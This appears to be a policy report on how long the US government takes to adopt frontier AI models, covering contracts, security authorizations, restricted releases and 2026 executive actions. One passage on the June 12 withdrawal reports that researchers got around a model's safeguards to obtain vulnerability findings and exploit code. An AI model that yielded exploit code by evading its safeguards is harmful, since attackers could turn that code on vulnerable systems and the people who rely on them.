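# The gap between a private AI lab's lead and a government's ability to use it

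## What must happen before a government can use a lab's model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write software, analyze documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments want them for defense, intelligence and administration. Private companies build nearly all of them. Industry accounts for over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The leading companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are called frontier labs.

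A government that wants a frontier model has to get it from a company. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), describes the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which only states held in the early Cold War. The United States ran the atomic bomb project itself, so once the bomb worked, the government already had it, along with the people who knew how to make more.

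A capability lead is the time by which one developer's best model is ahead of its nearest rival's. People often speak of countries in the same way. In August 2026, American experts told reporters that China was perhaps six months or less behind the United States. But that lead belongs to American firms. In March 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), some unnamed federal officials privately thought the country was 6 to 12 months ahead and saw Anthropic as a big reason for it. These figures are opinions, not measurements. Still, if the officials were right, the country owed much of its lead to a firm whose models the Pentagon had already barred in a dispute over terms of use.

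Conversion means putting a lab's model to work in government. The conversion lag is the time from the day a lab has a capability to the day a government uses it in real work.

### Why the delay matters

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the greatest advantage an AI lead could give, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. Its holder would have technological and other advantages great enough to dominate the world completely. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarizes the reasoning. Leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals. If AI improves slowly, a rival a few months behind is only a little weaker, but if it improves very fast, the leader could have superhuman systems while the rival has none, and could act before the rival caught up.

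In Bostrom's argument, the advantage belongs to a project or to the AI itself, and either might act without any government's help. The argument applies to a state only if the state can use the project's models while the lead lasts. Bostrom thought that large powers might monitor such projects or take control of them. Control would remove some of the delay, but soldiers and analysts would still need the model on their own networks and with their own data. Grace adds that extreme capability need not bring strategic advantage. The copies of an AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because many different parties would control them.

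Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's post, doubts that a small group could get so far ahead. He argues that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling or leasing them than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. If Christiano is right, conversion matters even more, since countries with access to similar models will differ mainly in how well they use them.

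An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, argues that AI ideas now cross borders within months or even weeks, so the advantage goes to whoever has the resources to build on a breakthrough and field it fastest. The United States is badly placed by that standard, according to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI strategy*, because the US military can take over a year to certify a vendor and its model.

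### From the lab to an analyst's desk

If a lab releases a model that reads long reports far better than the one at an American intelligence agency, an analyst there can try it at home that evening on public documents. Before she can use it on the secret reports she reads at work, her agency needs access to the model, a contract, agreed terms of use, a security authorization, hosting on a secure network, cleared staff and a connection to its own data. Analysts then have to develop new working habits, after which the model may have a measurable effect.

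Access is simple when a lab sells a model to everyone. In a restricted release, the lab gives the model only to chosen organizations, so the analyst's agency has to be one of them. Government policy can also give agencies different access. Officials told reporters that in the summer of 2026 the NSA was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, on an "experimental" basis. At the time, the Pentagon did not allow the use of Claude, Anthropic's main model, for intelligence analysis or for writing code.

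Next, the agency needs a funded contract. It can buy from the lab directly or through a company that already supplies the government. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with two such suppliers, the software company Palantir and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*).

The two sides must also agree on what the government may do with the model. The analyst only wants summaries, but the terms may cover a whole department, including colleagues who plan strikes or collect communications. In the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic insisted on limits to domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon excluded it, so even staff whose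 work involved neither lost the model.

After the contract is signed, engineers have to install a copy of the model on servers inside the analyst's air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. An official then has to accept in writing the security risk of running it, a step known as an authorization to operate (ATO). At an event covered in ClearanceJobs' *What AI looks like inside the CIA* (2026), two CIA officials warned vendors not to assume that software that works on an open network will also work on a classified one.

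A model can be installed many months before the government authorizes its use. On May 7, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had placed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for Top Secret work. The government had not yet accredited it, and a Microsoft executive declined to predict when it would, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). Microsoft (2025) announced the authorization on January 16, 2025, just over eight months later. By then Microsoft was offering a newer model, GPT-4o, as the headline of DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* indicates.

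People need approval too. The analyst already has a security clearance, but the engineers who install and repair the model may not, and their employer needs its own clearance. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a company cannot apply for one unless a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor sponsors it.

Suppose the model is now running on the secure network. It knows nothing of the agency's secret reports, because they were not in its training data. Training it on them would be risky, since the model might then reveal to one employee what the agency wants only another to know. German's article has an Iraq analyst as its example too: she has no business reading what secret sources report about Chinese military technology. The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it works in steps:

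1. The agency builds a searchable library of the documents that the analyst may see.
2. She types a question, say about the number of warships in the Gulf.
3. The system searches that library and passes the relevant extracts to the model.
4. The model writes an answer from them, and the system often erases the exchange when the session ends.

If she asks about China, the system finds nothing, because her library holds no Chinese files. Building such a library is laborious, since somebody has to convert messy internal files and unusual classified formats into searchable text. Larry Taxson, a CIA executive at the event ClearanceJobs covered, repeatedly described this data preparation as what the rest depends on.

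Even after an analyst gets the tool, she may keep working as before. Israel Soong, the CIA's deputy chief AI officer, said at the same event that culture and talent were greater barriers than technology. Part of the difficulty is learning when to trust an answer. Models fail in different ways, so people who have learned to catch one model's mistakes can miss those of its successor. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, said she worried about automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to a machine, in the early stages of a switch between models.

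The larger change is to how analysts work. Taxson imagines an analyst arriving in the morning to find that the system has already sorted the new intelligence. Soong wants AI agents that find gaps in what the agency knows and propose ways to fill them. To work this way, an office must reconsider which judgments people make and which tasks they hand over. Faster searching alone will not bring about this change.

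Only then can the agency look for an effect, such as earlier warnings or fewer overlooked reports. Login counts would not show one, so Hegseth's strategy calls for measuring mission impact as well as usage. The gains so far are uneven. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, open-source intelligence, which draws on public material such as social media and commercial satellite images, has arguably advanced the most. Its data are plentiful and unclassified, so its analysts avoid some of the waiting that the Iraq analyst faces.

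Much of this work can happen at the same time. Lawyers can negotiate price and terms of use together. A sponsor can start a company's clearance as early as the bidding phase if bidders need classified information to take part. Engineers can install a model before anyone authorizes it, as Microsoft did, while the agency prepares its documents and trains staff on an older model. Approvals for different networks can also overlap. Microsoft (2025) reports that its OpenAI service received separate approvals for sensitive unclassified, Top Secret and Secret work between September 2024 and early February 2025. Other steps must happen in order, because the analyst cannot give the model secret files until it is authorized, and she cannot build habits around it until she has it.

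The total delay is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, which can be much shorter than the sum of all the steps. In a hypothetical case, the contract takes 4 months, the company's clearance 6, data preparation 5, and installation and authorization 8. Installation and authorization cannot begin until the contract and clearance are in place. Done one after another, these steps take 23 months. If the contract, clearance and data work all start on the first day, the total is 14 months, 6 for the clearance and 8 for installation and authorization. Halving the contract time would not shorten this total, because the clearance takes longer.

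### The first model and the ones after it

An analyst who has waited for a model to be approved may soon hear of a better one. The Atlantic Council (2026) counted about eighteen frontier models from the leading labs in eight months, roughly one every two weeks. How long she waits for the next model depends on whether its vendor already has one on her network. First-entry lag is the delay before a vendor's first model is approved for a network. Update lag is the delay for each later version from the same vendor, and it is usually shorter because the contract, clearances, servers and data links already exist.

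Update lag can be very short. An anonymous Pentagon official cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer said that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That is one case, from an official defending the department's record, and the article does not identify the network. Hegseth's strategy sets a target of having the latest models in place within 30 days of public release. At the pace the Atlantic Council observed, labs would together release two newer models in those 30 days, and about eighteen in a wait as long as GPT-4's.

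Changing vendors brings back the longer delay. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, and the swap itself takes minutes. But a replacement for Claude on a classified network would need its own security reviews, and engineers would have to rebuild the connections around it one by one. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. So an agency that updates one vendor's models within days can still be slow to benefit when a different lab takes the lead.

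President Trump addressed the delay on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum aims to speed up the use of AI in defense and intelligence, under four headings: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance that systems are reliable and under government control, and accountability of commanders and agency heads. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to revise their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors, "closing the capability gap" between what the public and national security staff can use.

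The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), burdened AI adoption. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who contributed to the article alongside Nguyen, sees more continuity than change between the two memorandums. The past three administrations all made AI adoption a priority, and federal use has accelerated, but clear bottlenecks remain, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

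The gap that Trump wants to close is also narrower than the conversion lag. He compares government staff with the public, and Hegseth's 30 days begin at public release. A lab has a model for some time before releasing it, and staff need more time after it arrives to do anything useful with it. The whole delay has three parts:

conversion lag = (release − lab has the capability) + (approval − release) + (real use − approval)

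Hegseth's target covers only the middle part. That part can be negative if an agency approves a model before its public release. It can also last four days while the analyst's reports stay the same for another year. Whether a lead of about six months survives depends on the combined length of all three parts and on how long the rival's government takes to complete its own.

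## Can a government get a lab's best models at all?

A government often cannot buy a lab's best model. Frontier models reach users in four tiers. The lab's own staff get a new model first. The lab may then give it to chosen organizations in a restricted release, and later sell a version to the public. The fourth tier consists of versions that run on government networks. Labs sometimes skip a tier, and the model can differ a good deal from one tier to the next.

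Anthropic's Mythos models went through the first three tiers in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the weeks before April 7, the company's staff used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's developers. It does not give the date training ended, and many of Anthropic's chosen partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so outsiders cannot tell how long Anthropic's staff had it to themselves.

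The restricted release became public knowledge on April 7. Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, which block many cybersecurity requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

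Models have taken between four days and eight months to move into the fourth tier. A Gemini model took four days, according to the Pentagon official's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026. GPT-4 took eight months to get its Top Secret authorization, which came in January 2025.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because the model could help attackers as much as defenders. For example, it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix such flaws before other people had similar models.

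Anthropic chose 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. No government agency was among the launch partners. Partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning code for flaws and testing their own systems against attack, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

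On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations with members in more than 15 countries. Each organization had to meet the company's security requirements first. By then, the roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

These companies already had Mythos, but federal agencies had to ask for it. Several wrote to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to find out whether they could use it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The model could show the Departments of Energy and the Treasury, which help protect the electric grid and the financial system, where companies and local governments were open to attack.

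Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed Cabinet departments that OMB was setting up protections so that their agencies could begin using Mythos. He neither promised access nor gave a timeline, according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. An official then said that OMB's examination of the model was not giving agencies any access, according to Nextgov's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies,'* (2026). Barbaccia also mentioned safeguards for "potentially releasing a modified version of the model", so agencies might have received a different version of Mythos from the one Apple and Microsoft were using.

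The White House discussed terms directly with Anthropic, and two people told Axios that agencies might have the model within weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a meeting on April 17 that the White House called "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The two sides were also in court. The Pentagon had barred Anthropic from its contracts, though other departments could still do business with it. One administration official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic, while another accused the company of using "fear tactics" about hacking to win friends in government.

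### The June executive order

In May, President Trump scrapped a draft executive order that would have required AI companies to submit their models for a safety review. David Sacks, who had run White House AI policy until earlier that year, was among those who persuaded him that the 90-day review would help Chinese competitors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The order that Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. Its text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

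1. Officials run classified tests of how well a model can carry out or support cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

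The 30 days come before a restricted release, so the government's head start on the public can be much longer than 30 days. A 30-day window for Mythos Preview would have opened by early March, three months before the public got Fable 5. But the order sets conditions on use, confidentiality and intellectual property for this access, so an analyst who tests a model cannot assume that she may also use it for her ordinary work.

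The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies possible gaps in the order. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The report also notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and relies on existing funds.

### The June 12 withdrawal

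Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted without waiting for the voluntary process. On June 12, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. Fortune (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

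The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work and that weaker models could do it too. It reported that eight other models produced the same demonstration in its tests, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic ran those tests itself and has an interest in the result. If it is right, the ban did little to keep the capabilities Amazon found from attackers, who could get them from other models.

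To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless programming requests. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. There were about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

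The legal basis was doubtful. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the Commerce Department holds that potential access alone does not count, and a model's future answers do not exist yet. The department could instead have put the models themselves on its control list. A Biden-era rule had created a category that would have covered them, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

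Other developers soon felt the effect. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. The administration had cleared a broad launch within 12 days, by July 8. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats this as proof that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, arguing that a company that has just watched a competitor lose its newest products will not feel free to refuse a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's restricted release.

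On paper they are wrong, because Trump wrote in the order that it authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance. But OpenAI's case is good evidence for their view, because the company changed its plans and then waited for approval. It is harder to say how the system works now, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The unknowns Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to the secrecy and the lack of explicit authority from Congress.

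### Testing, blocking and using

A government can test a model's capabilities, block others from having the model, or use it for its own work. In 2026 the US government acquired the first two powers much faster than the third.

The government could already do some testing, because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic says it has worked with the government on such tests for nearly two years, and that officials helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The June order extended this arrangement, and the new framework was ready about two months later. In August, officials told the largest labs that they would check new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems. Open models, whose code users can customize, are exempt, according to The Philadelphia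 Inquirer.

Blocking was even faster. The directive came three days after Fable 5's release and took effect immediately, under powers the Commerce Department believed it already had.

Government use of the models took longer. Two months after Mythos Preview was announced, Trump was still telling officials to arrange for agencies to get such models. His June 2 order gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue guidance, partly to help civilian agencies obtain covered models "where appropriate". The procurement changes in his June 5 memorandum were not due until October. According to Government Executive (2026), the memorandum reflected a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly. The NSA was an exception and was using Mythos experimentally by that summer.

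The difference arises because a government needs less to test or block a model than to use one. A few evaluators can test a model with the lab's help, and Anthropic has offered to assign technical staff to work beside them. Officials can block a model by sending a letter, provided the company obeys it. To use a model, an agency needs a contract, authorization, data and trained staff, which a presidential order can't supply at once.

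The government's powers can also work against each other. In the memorandum of June 5, the White House told agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that the military depends on. A week later, the government forced a company to switch off its two newest models, and organizations defending critical infrastructure lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Testing, however, can help the government use a model. Officials who see a model 30 days before its restricted release can start work on the contract and the data early, if the conditions of access let them tell their colleagues about it.

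### How much capability a delay costs

How far a delay sets a government back depends on how fast models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025, METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024.

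If D is the doubling time and t is the delay, the newest models complete tasks longer than those the waiting agency's model can manage by this factor:

factor = 2^(t/D)

METR's seven-month figure predates Mythos and GPT-5.6, so the table also shows an assumed faster rate of one doubling every four months.

| Delay | Example | Factor if D is 7 months | Factor if D is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Hegseth's target for new models | 1.1 | 1.2 |
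| 9 weeks | Mythos Preview's announcement to Fable 5's release | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 120 days | Trump's deadline for new procurement rules | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 months | GPT-4's wait for Top Secret authorization | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 12 months | A year's delay | 3.3 | 8.0 |

At either rate, a 30-day delay makes little difference. A year's delay leaves an agency with a model that can handle tasks only a third or an eighth as long as those the newest models can handle. These factors compare the models, and the agency's work may gain much less from the ability to handle longer tasks. For example, an analyst who only wants summaries of short reports may lose almost nothing.

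Another rate leads to a similar answer. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army researcher, writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. At that rate, it halves roughly every seven and a half months. However, this rate measures required computing power, so it also means that rivals can match today's abilities sooner.

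Governments may not have to build the models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Dotterrer put these models three months behind the best ones in early 2026. The gap may be wider for the most dangerous skills. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and not all of those companies release open weights.

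Suppose an American agency waits eight months to use a new closed model. If an open model of equal ability appears after three months and a foreign army approves it four months later, the army will start using it a month before the agency starts using the closed model. If the open model takes 12 months to appear and approval still takes four, the agency will start eight months before the army.

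## How long does it take to buy a frontier model?

A US agency can sign its first contract for a frontier model within about three months if it uses one of the faster legal routes. On the standard route, it may wait two years just to get funding.

### The standard route

Suppose that an Army office decided in October 2026 to buy a model for summarizing reports. On the standard route, it would go through these steps:

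1. The office writes its requirements, and senior officials approve them.
2. It requests money in a future budget.
3. Once Congress provides the money, the office invites companies to compete.
4. It chooses a winner and waits out any protest from the losers.
5. If it wants to keep the model for years, it sets up a program of record, which has its own line in the budget and a manager responsible for it.

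The federal fiscal year begins on October 1. When the office made its decision, fiscal 2027 had just started and the Pentagon was already well into preparing its request for fiscal 2028, so the office's first realistic chance to get money in the budget would be fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. Congress often adds to the wait. Trump signed the defense policy act for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025, 78 days into the year it covered, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. When the spending bills are late too, agencies rely on stopgap funding, which generally does not allow them to start new programs.

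Protests can delay a purchase by months or years. A losing bidder can complain to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which has 100 days to decide, and work usually stops in the meantime. Lawsuits can take longer. In October 2019, the Pentagon chose Microsoft for a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and Amazon sued. The Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021 and signed replacements with four companies in December 2022, more than three years after choosing Microsoft.

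The budget cycle also forces the Army office to describe a product two years before it can buy it. At the doubling times used earlier, the newest models would by then complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long as the newest models could when the office wrote its requirements. The office gets an old model if the contract names a specific one, but it at least starts with a current model if the contract covers each new version. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) notes that Hegseth's strategy makes his 30-day target for new models "a primary procurement criterion", which favors contracts that cover each new version.

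Most official figures for how long the whole buying process takes are for weapons programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major programs take an average of over 12 years to deliver a capability, more than three times ChatGPT's age when the report was published. The Pentagon's rapid pathway is intended to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology.

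Weapons timelines are a poor guide to how long it takes to buy a model, because much of the 12 years goes into designing and building the weapon, while a lab has already built its model. They matter more when the model is part of a weapon. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, explains that the Army usually manages an AI targeting aid for a ground vehicle through the office responsible for the vehicle. The vehicle program shapes the aid's contract and tests, so the aid can end up on the vehicle's schedule.

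### Faster routes

The Pentagon can avoid much of this with an other transaction agreement, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a binding deal for research and prototypes that is exempt from many of the rules for ordinary contracts. AI companies tend to like such deals. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contract rules, which he ranks among the biggest obstacles to working with it. They wanted contracts they could negotiate, sign promptly and revise as the work went on, so Bowne recommends other transactions.

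But the agreement covers only a prototype, so wide use needs a second deal. The law lets the Pentagon skip a new competition for that deal if it held one for the prototype and the prototype succeeded. The public also learns less. When the Pentagon announced its 2025 agreement with OpenAI, it did not say what the company would build. An OpenAI spokesperson said the applications were "yet to be determined", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*.

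A commercial solutions opening is a quick way to choose a company. The agency publishes a problem, and companies propose products they already have or can adapt. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, says it often makes awards this way within 60 to 90 days. Its openings lead to other transaction agreements, so the agency still gets a prototype and has to arrange wider use separately.

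An agency can also buy a model through a company that already has a government contract. OpenAI's models reached classified networks through Microsoft, and Anthropic's through Palantir and Amazon, before either lab had its own Pentagon award. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude, through Palantir, was still the only model available on the military's classified systems. If so, Microsoft's Top Secret authorization a year earlier had not yet led to general military use of OpenAI's models on those systems.

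An agency that buys through a reseller gives up some knowledge of what it is buying. In October 2026, the Pentagon told its buyers to get enough information from contractors to judge whether a language model meets the administration's rules on political neutrality. According to its guidance, sellers closer to the developer can generally provide more information (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A reseller may be unable to answer questions about how the lab trained its model.

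The cheapest route is a government-wide discount. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, reached an agreement with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025). Nine days later, it announced a similar arrangement for Google's Gemini (GSA, 2025). These prices are promotional. The $0.47 rate for Gemini expired on September 30, 2026, according to *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, a page from Carahsoft, which resells Gemini. An agency whose staff depend on the tool then has little power to negotiate the next price. A discounted license also does not make a model available on a secret network.

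### The $200 million awards

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made direct agreements with four frontier labs to develop AI agents for military, intelligence and office work (CDAO, 2025). Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling limits what the government may spend but doesn't commit it to spending anything. Money is obligated once the government is legally committed to paying it.

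The table shows the Pentagon's commitments when it made the awards and when each lab's model reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models on unclassified work. The figures for Google, xAI and Anthropic come from the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), which lists AIQ Phase LLC as the recipient of the award that matches xAI's.

| Lab | Award | Ceiling | Obligated at award | Model on GenAI.mil | Time from award |
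|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 16, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 31, 2026 | 14.5 months |
| Google | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | December 2025 | About 5 months |
| xAI | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 31, 2026 | 13.5 months |
| Anthropic | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | Not added | – |

The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the Pentagon obligated only about $8 million, or 1%. At the time, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted OpenAI's one-year deal with other big technology contracts, which often spread a large sum over many years and guarantee only a small part of it.

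Later evidence weakens this contrast. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a public record of the award, shows that by March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027, but the total obligated was still $2.0 million. The award's potential value had risen by one dollar. The Pentagon may have committed more since then, or through other contracts, but nothing in this record suggests that OpenAI was working at anything close to a $200 million scale.

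Federal AI contracts with high ceilings but little money obligated have become more common. According to Brookings, the money obligated rose from $261 million to $675 million between 2022 and 2024, while the contracts' potential value rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion. The obligated share fell from about 74% to 15%. So a contract's announced value is a bad measure of how much AI the government is getting. GAO made a similar complaint about weapons in June 2026, saying that officials often measure success by money spent rather than capability delivered.

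It is hard to tell what the labs delivered under these agreements. The Intercept (2026) had to sue for the contracts, and many of the more than 400 pages it obtained are heavily redacted. The labs agreed to build prototypes and, according to the AI Now Institute, to run exercises forecasting the risks of future models. The institute's chief scientist doubts that labs are as good at such forecasts as the contracts imply.

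By early March 2026, less than eight months after Anthropic's award, the Pentagon was using the company's technology under the $200 million program to analyze imagery and other intelligence. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes this work as separate from the Palantir partnership.

The GenAI.mil dates are a less direct measure of delivery, because the portal may have drawn on other contracts. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced new agreements with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to supply products through the portal (SiliconANGLE, *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic*, 2026). By February, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were also available on some other unclassified systems, Axios reported. The GenAI.mil dates do show when most of the department could first use each model, since the portal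 is open to more than 3 million people (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

### What reform has changed

On April 9, 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to produce a plan within 60 days for reforming its purchasing, with a first preference for commercial products and a general preference for other transactions. The four labs' awards followed within about three months, and all were other transaction agreements. The order may have encouraged the CDAO to use this method, but the Pentagon had already been making such agreements for years.

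A wider Acquisition Transformation Strategy followed in November 2025. GAO's 2026 assessment came too soon to evaluate it, but GAO had found in 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same purpose, and development remained slow. GAO also reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on how to buy AI. Courtney argues that the latest directives still don't give program managers enough practical instruction. Hegseth's strategy created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law, but Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have already caused delays.

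The procurement review that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 was due by October 3. By early December, neither the White House nor the Pentagon appeared to have published a result. The memorandum does not require publication, so the agencies may have finished the review quietly. The Pentagon did issue new buying guidance on October 20, but Harper traces it to a 2025 order against "woke" AI, not to the review. The guidance gives buyers templates for demanding documents from vendors and for writing neutrality requirements into contracts. The underlying rules are mandatory, so each purchase of a language model now involves some extra paperwork.

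NSPM-11 removes barriers but also adds conditions. The White House told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, and limited exceptions to one year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects officials to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Vendors would then have more to negotiate, even if the rest of the process gets shorter.

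### Where the delay is now

Making a model available to staff can now take longer than signing a first contract. The Pentagon announced on February 9, 2026, that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, almost eight months after OpenAI's award. Staff got access 203 days later, on August 31. That wait was more than twice the 60 to 90 days in which DIU often makes an award. Vincent's report does not explain the wait, but the product had to clear security approval for sensitive unclassified data. Courtney writes that such authorizations routinely take three to six months or longer in all three military services.

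The decision to buy had also taken much longer than the purchase. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A Pentagon task force started studying this kind of AI in mid-2023 and gave it a qualified approval in December 2024, according to Breaking Defense. OpenAI's award came six months later, about 31 months after ChatGPT's release. A faster contracting method could have saved only a small part of that time.

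Contracts can still cause delays after the first one is signed. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to extend the labs' agreements to classified networks. OpenAI signed an expanded version on February 6, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026), which summarized The Intercept's documents. The same negotiation with Anthropic turned into the dispute over terms of use, and Claude never reached GenAI.mil.

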